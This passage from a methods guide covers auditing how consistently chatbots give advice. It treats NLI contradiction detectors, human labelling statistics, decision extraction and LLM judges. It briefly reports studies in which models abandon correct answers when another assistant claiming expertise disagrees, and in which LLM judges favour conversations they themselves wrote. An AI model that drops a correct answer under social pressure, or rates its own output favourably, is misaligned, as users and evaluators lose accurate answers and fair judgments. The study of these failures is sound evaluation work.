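An auditor can adapt the hypothesis-only test to check whether a detector is comparing two answers. The auditor tests each answer as the hypothesis with three different premises: the other answer in its pair, an empty text, and the same chatbot's answer to an unrelated question. Using the same chatbot keeps the style constant, and the unrelated answer should be about as long as the one it replaces.

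Nearly every flag on an unrelated pair is a false alarm. Suppose a detector flags 23% of one chatbot's real pairs and 9% of another's, but also flags 20% and 5% of their unrelated pairs. The gap between the chatbots is about the same for real and unrelated pairs, so it probably comes from how they write rather than what they decide. Scores with an empty premise are harder to interpret, because SNLI and MNLI contain nothing like an empty premise. Still, reading the 20 answers with the highest contradiction scores in that test is a quick way to find words that trigger flags.

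This check can't show whether the detector relies on word overlap, because unrelated answers share few words. It also doesn't measure the detector's specificity on real pairs, so subtracting one rate from the other would be a mistake.

Swapping the two answers is an even simpler check, and audits that score both orders already have the data. Contradiction should hold in either order, so a detector that flags a pair in only one order has made a mistake. Suppose it flags 100 of 2,000 pairs in both orders and another 200 in only one. The auditor could report a contradiction rate of 5% by requiring both orders to agree, or 15% by accepting either. The check misses errors that are the same in both orders. For example, a detector that treats matching words as entailment will miss a reversal between two similarly worded answers whichever comes first.

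Another useful check is to compare each answer with itself, which should give entailment with a probability near 1. The question-and-answer template that Pishehvar and colleagues tried lowered entailment even for nearly identical texts, which a self-comparison would probably have revealed at once.

An auditor can train a very simple model to predict the detector's verdicts, to see how far surface features could explain them. The model's only inputs are the number of negation words in each answer, whether only one answer has any, the length of each answer, and the share of words the two have in common. The auditor trains it on the verdicts for half the questions and tests it on the rest. If it predicts those verdicts almost perfectly, or its predictions rank the chatbots in the same order as the detector does, the audit may be measuring style rather than consistency.

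Pishehvar and colleagues showed why such a baseline matters when they tested whether disagreement among a small model's answers signalled error. On made-up arithmetic problems, the chance that a wrongly answered question had a higher disagreement score than a correctly answered one was 83% in one run and 87% in another. But a rule that only counted the digits and operations in the question did about as well (84% and 83%). On a set of school maths problems, disagreement again scored 87%, while the better of two difficulty measures scored only 65%. The disagreement results alone would not have shown that the measure was useful only on the school problems.

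The detector may not be using a shortcut even if the baseline predicts its verdicts well. Chatbots may well reverse a decision by adding "not", so negation would partly predict even a perfect detector's verdicts. The baseline also covers only the features that the auditor thought to include. Once human labels exist, the auditor can make a better comparison by testing whether the detector predicts those labels better than the baseline does.

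Logical rules provide another check that doesn't need gold labels. Wu and Last (2025), in *Transitive self-consistency evaluation of NLI models without gold labels*, tested four classifiers trained on MNLI against rules that link the labels of three texts, A, B and C. The last column gives the range of violation rates on MNLI sentences.

| Label for A and B | Label for B and C | Label for A and C must be | Violations |
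|---|---|---|---|
| entailment | entailment | entailment | 6–10% |
| entailment | contradiction | contradiction | 26–35% |
| neutral | entailment | anything but contradiction | 2–5% |
| neutral | contradiction | anything but entailment | 1–2% |

Wu and Last took a premise (A) and its hypothesis (B), and made a third sentence (C) by replacing one word of B with its antonym. They used only cases in which the classifier labelled B and C the same way in both orders. In one example, A was about possible future regulation, B was "Regulation is a possibility for the future," and C replaced "future" with "past". The classifier correctly labelled A as entailing B, and B and C as contradictory, but it also labelled A as entailing C. A detector with this fault could miss a one-word reversal when one of the answers is longer.

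An auditor can check whether a detector's labels are logically consistent by using the chatbot's existing answers, without antonyms. Ten answers to one question form 720 ordered triples. Suppose answer A recommends repair and gives a price, B only recommends repair, and C recommends a new machine. If A entails B, then any answer that contradicts B also contradicts A. So if the detector labels A as entailing B and B as contradicting C, but labels A and C neutral, at least one of the three labels is wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

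As Wu and Last point out, a classifier can also be consistent and wrong. A classifier that labels every pair neutral breaks no rules, because each rule needs at least one entailment or contradiction to apply. Long answers rarely entail each other, so an auditor should report how many triples the rules applied to, as well as how many broke them.

### Test pairs with a known relation

Writing test pairs takes more effort, but the auditor then knows the right verdict for each one. The pairs should vary style and decision separately. Otherwise, a detector that reacts to the word "not" can do well because every reversal in the test contains that word.

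The table shows a full set for one question, whether to repair or replace an old washing machine. The reference answer is "You should repair the machine rather than replace it. A new door seal costs about 40 dollars." Each variant replaces the first sentence and keeps the second, except the one in the last row, which also changes the price.

| Change | Same decision as the reference | Opposite decision |
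|---|---|---|
| Almost none | You should repair the washer rather than replace it. | You should replace the washer rather than repair it. |
| Reworded | Fixing your washer makes more sense than buying a new one. | Buying a new washer makes more sense than fixing yours. |
| Lengthened | Unplug the machine and dry the floor first. Check whether the guarantee still applies. Ask a local shop for a written quote. You should repair the machine rather than replace it. | Unplug the machine and dry the floor first. Check whether the guarantee still applies. Ask a local shop for a written quote. You should replace the machine rather than repair it. |
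| Hedged | It is hard to be certain without seeing the machine, but I would probably repair it rather than replace it. | It is hard to be certain without seeing the machine, but I would probably replace it rather than repair it. |
| Negated | Do not replace the machine. Repair it. | Do not repair the machine. Replace it. |
| Other people's view added | Many people would replace the machine, but you should repair it. | Many people would repair the machine, but you should replace it. |
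| Different price | You should repair the machine rather than replace it. A new door seal costs about 90 dollars. | You should replace the machine rather than repair it. A new door seal costs about 90 dollars. |

The detector compares each of the 14 variants with the reference in both orders. An ideal reversal detector would flag every answer that gives the opposite decision and no answer that gives the same one.

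Comparing the rows shows which changes cause errors. Suppose that, over 50 questions, the detector flags 4% of the answers that keep the decision and barely change the wording, and 30% of those that keep the decision but state it with a negation. The decision is the same in both rows, so the negated wording must account for the extra 26 points. If the detector misses reversals mainly when the wording is almost unchanged, word overlap is the likely cause. The last row shows whether the detector also flags side conflicts, as an accurate NLI model would.

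In an audit based on clustering, the same-decision answers should join the reference answer's cluster unless they add or change a detail.

One question is weak evidence, because even if 50 sets produce no errors in a given cell of the table, the true error rate for that cell could still be as high as 6%. A language model can write the other 49 sets, but somebody has to check them. For *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 write 1,200 pairs of conversations, with a single flaw, such as a self-contradiction, planted in one conversation of each pair. Automatic checks rejected 379 pairs. The researchers read 120 of the rest and found 17 with wrong or ambiguous labels, mostly among the pairs that were hardest for LLM judges. An auditor should therefore reread the pairs that the detector gets wrong before concluding that the detector is at fault.

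Test pairs are also tidier than real answers, which may spread a decision over several paragraphs. The pairs show what can mislead a detector, but not how often that happens in the audit, so their error rates shouldn't be used to correct the audit's results.

### Labels from two people

To measure the detector's error rates, two people have to read pairs of answers from the audit itself and judge only whether someone could follow both recommendations, ignoring prices, tone and extra tips. They shouldn't know the detector's verdict or which chatbot wrote the answers, and they need an option for answers that don't recommend anything.

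People seem to agree more when the question is narrow. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), annotators rated the general consistency of chatbot dialogue from 1 to 6. After the researchers reduced the ratings to consistent or inconsistent, annotators agreed with each other 73% of the time, with a kappa of 0.30. *FPCO-Dialog* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2026) asked only whether a chatbot had corrected a user's false description of an image, and two annotators reached a kappa of 0.86. Both annotators were among the paper's authors, which probably helped too.

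Kappa is worth reporting alongside raw agreement because reversals are likely to be rare. If two people each called 5% of pairs reversals at random, they would still agree on 90.5% of pairs. If they agreed on 95%, kappa would be only 0.47.

Rarity also makes a simple random sample inefficient, so it is better to sample flagged and unflagged pairs separately, and to do so for each chatbot. Suppose a detector flags 23% of a chatbot's pairs. Two people label 200 flagged pairs and find 35 reversals, then label 200 unflagged pairs and find 3. Weighting each group by its share of the audit gives the reversal rate:

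$$0.23 \times \frac{35}{200} + 0.77 \times \frac{3}{200} \approx 0.040 + 0.012 = 0.052$$

Sensitivity is the flagged share of that total, 0.040/0.052, or about 78%. Specificity, weighted the same way, is about 80%. An auditor who pooled all 400 labels without the weights would get a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 54%.

The sensitivity estimate is imprecise because it depends on only three reversals found among the unflagged pairs. The 95% interval for the share of reversals among unflagged pairs runs from about 0.3% to 4.3%, so sensitivity could be anywhere from about 55% to 94%. If missed reversals matter most, the auditor should label more unflagged pairs.

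A different sample can show that false alarms are rare. It has to consist of consistent pairs chosen without regard to the detector's verdict, since unflagged pairs can't contain any false alarms. If the detector flags none of $n$ such pairs, the highest false-alarm rate $r$ that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies $(1-r)^n = 0.05$. For 300 pairs,

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

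Finding no false alarms in 300 consistent pairs limits the false-alarm rate to about 1%, and a single false alarm raises that limit to about 1.6%. With no false alarms in $n$ pairs, the limit is about $3/n$. Comparing ten-sentence answers sentence by sentence requires a rate of 1 in 2,000, and confirming that rate would take about 6,000 comparisons without an error. These figures assume independent pairs, so 300 pairs from only 30 questions would provide less information.

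Each chatbot needs its own sample of labelled responses. Ma and colleagues labelled 18 responses from each of 20 models, but a grader that gets all 18 right could still have an error rate of 15%. Fiedler suggests reporting how much J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) differs between the models. A large difference suggests that the models' results should not all be corrected with the same error rates.

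Labelling instructions usually need revision, and it is easy to keep revising them until the results look good. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), an audit of mental-health advice, guarded against this by splitting 300 responses in advance. It used 100 to improve the instructions and scored its automatic judge on the other 200 only once.

The test pairs are meant to show why a detector fails, which even good labels don't do. Two people can misread technical advice in the same way, so an audit of medical answers needs clinicians.

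### Comparing decisions instead of prose

If a detector fails these checks, an auditor can extract the decision from each answer and compare only the decisions. Flathers and colleagues did this for 35,055 answers from 41 models to questions about 19 invented patients. GPT-5.6 Luna listed every treatment named in an answer and marked each as recommended, neutral, advised against or mixed. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, was 0.83 between Luna and people on whether an answer advised against a treatment, and 0.84 between two people. With all four categories, it was 0.67 between Luna and people and 0.61 between two people.

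Once decisions are in this form, a program can compare them without an NLI model, so length or a stray "not" no longer affects the comparison. Any errors now come from the extraction. Flathers and colleagues counted conditional recommendations as recommendations, so a similar audit of household advice would treat "repair it" and "repair it if the quote is under 100 dollars" as the same decision. Simpler extraction methods can lose more information. The program that Pishehvar and colleagues wrote keeps either a final number or the last sentence, which in a chatbot's advice may be an offer of further help.

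A fixed answer format makes extraction unnecessary, because reversals can be counted directly. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, gave five models 1,989 yes-or-no questions with evidence, then asked them to reconsider after another assistant disagreed. GPT-4o mini reversed 16.9% of its correct answers when the prompt described the other assistant as a specialist, and 10.0% when it didn't.

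This format narrows what the audit covers. Tang and Lin left out questions whose answer was "maybe" or neutral, and a chatbot may be least consistent on those. They also kept only answers that a program could read, so an auditor who does the same should report how many of each chatbot's answers were discarded. Consistency in a fixed format may not mean consistency in prose, as GPT-4's results in the wargame study suggest.

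Tang and Lin's results also show that some reversals are improvements. A model that starts at 90% accuracy becomes more accurate only if it is more than nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. Of the nine models they tested, only Claude Opus 4.8 passed this break-even point when a specialist disagreed.

Structured ratings are another way to avoid comparing prose. Flathers and colleagues had 29 of their models rate long lists of treatments for the same patients, from −3 (clearly wrong or harmful) to +3 (excellent). Between 3% and 14% of each model's recommendations were treatments that it had rated below zero. Most of the apparent contradictions they examined were not real ones, because the models were rating each treatment as a first choice, while their answers usually recommended it for later or limited use. Of 293 answers that mentioned either of two antipsychotics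 for obsessive-compulsive disorder, 291 presented the drug as an addition to other treatment or as an option after a partial response.

The range also depended on the wording of the question, falling to 0–7% when the prompt didn't ask about a particular type of treatment. An auditor who compares ratings with recommendations should therefore ask for both in the same terms. Agreement between the two doesn't mean the advice is good. Only 4% of Qwen3-8B's recommendations were for treatments it had rated below zero, but 15% were for treatments that the other models rated below zero.

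### Translating answers into logic

A more ambitious alternative translates each answer into a formal statement and uses a logic solver to check whether all the statements can be true together. This can expose conflicts that comparing answers two at a time would miss. Suppose three answers recommend spending 400 dollars on a repair, spending 400 dollars on insurance, and keeping the total under 600 dollars. Any two of these recommendations can be followed together, but not all three.

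Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, built such a system for logic problems on topics such as scheduling and access rules. About 93% of the translations they checked by hand were correct, although they give the number of cases as 100 in the text and 160 in the table. If errors are independent, both translations in a pair would be correct about 86% of the time at that rate.

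The program decides whether a statement is positive or negative partly by searching for negation words, which mislead NLI models and could cause errors here too. When a translation fails, the system records the answer as "unknown". An unknown answer can't conflict with any other answer, so these failures would hide reversals in an audit.

Free-form advice is harder to translate than answers to logic problems. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) used Gemini and human annotators to translate three models' answers about moral dilemmas. They report contradiction rates of up to 78%, which is seven of nine pairs of answers. In one example, a Llama model, asked twice about lying to a dying mother with dementia, replied both times that the right choice depended on the circumstances. Nokhiz and colleagues found a conflict because one answer based the judgment on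 motives and consequences, and the other on a duty to weigh honesty against harm. But that difference would give a reader no reason to act differently.

The two questions weren't equivalent either. One asked whether lying was morally correct, and the other asked whether telling the truth was. A model with a firm view should have answered yes to one and no to the other, so opposite answers would have suggested consistency.

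### LLM judges

An LLM judge can read both answers in full and decide only whether the recommendations conflict. How well it does this depends on the task. Ma and colleagues used GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as judges, and both agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other (kappas of 0.83 to 0.86). On the broader task of judging consistency in dialogue, Abdulhai and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model agreed with people on 80% of ratings (average kappa of 0.55). On one measure of consistency in casual chat, the model agreed with people only half the time.

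Checking a judge against a second judge is a poor substitute for checking it against a person. The two judges in Ma and colleagues' study agreed with each other (kappa 0.96) more than with either annotator. They must therefore have shared most of their disagreements with people, and comparing the judges would not have revealed those.

In *RankJudge*, Tang and colleagues planted flaws in conversations and tested whether 21 judges could pick the better conversation, find the flawed turn and name the type of flaw. Weaker judges chose the category "evasion" too often, the weakest by 42 percentage points. A judge in an audit might similarly label most pairs compatible. A test set with equal numbers of reversals and agreements would reveal this bias.

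Judges also did better on conversations they had written themselves. GPT-5.5 ranked second on its own conversations but seventh on those written by Claude Opus 4.7, while Opus 4.7 ranked third on its own and eleventh on GPT-5.5's. An auditor should avoid using a chatbot to judge its own answers. Four revised prompts failed to bring Opus 4.7 up to the accuracy of the older Opus 4.6, so better prompts may not fix a weak judge. Tang and colleagues recommend changing the judge instead.

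None of these tests measured how well judges find reversals between two long pieces of advice, and newer judges may do better. An LLM judge needs the same checks as an NLI model, including swapping the two answers and using human labels for each chatbot. Some test pairs should contain bad advice from the chatbot, because a judge may rely on its own knowledge instead of the text.

### What an audit should report

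Lee and colleagues note that evaluations with LLM judges typically give a single estimate without a confidence interval. A reader of a consistency audit needs that interval and several other details:

- the exact version of the detector or judge, the cut-off, and the rule for combining the two directions
- the number of questions, answers and pairs for each chatbot, with the number of answers left out and why
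- the share of pairs that truncation shortened
- for each chatbot, the share of unrelated pairs flagged and the share of real pairs flagged in only one order
- error rates on the test pairs for each type of change
- agreement between the two labellers before they settled their differences
- sensitivity and specificity for each chatbot, with the number of labelled pairs behind each figure
- reversal rates before and after correction, with intervals for each chatbot and for the differences between them
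- a random selection of flagged and unflagged pairs in full
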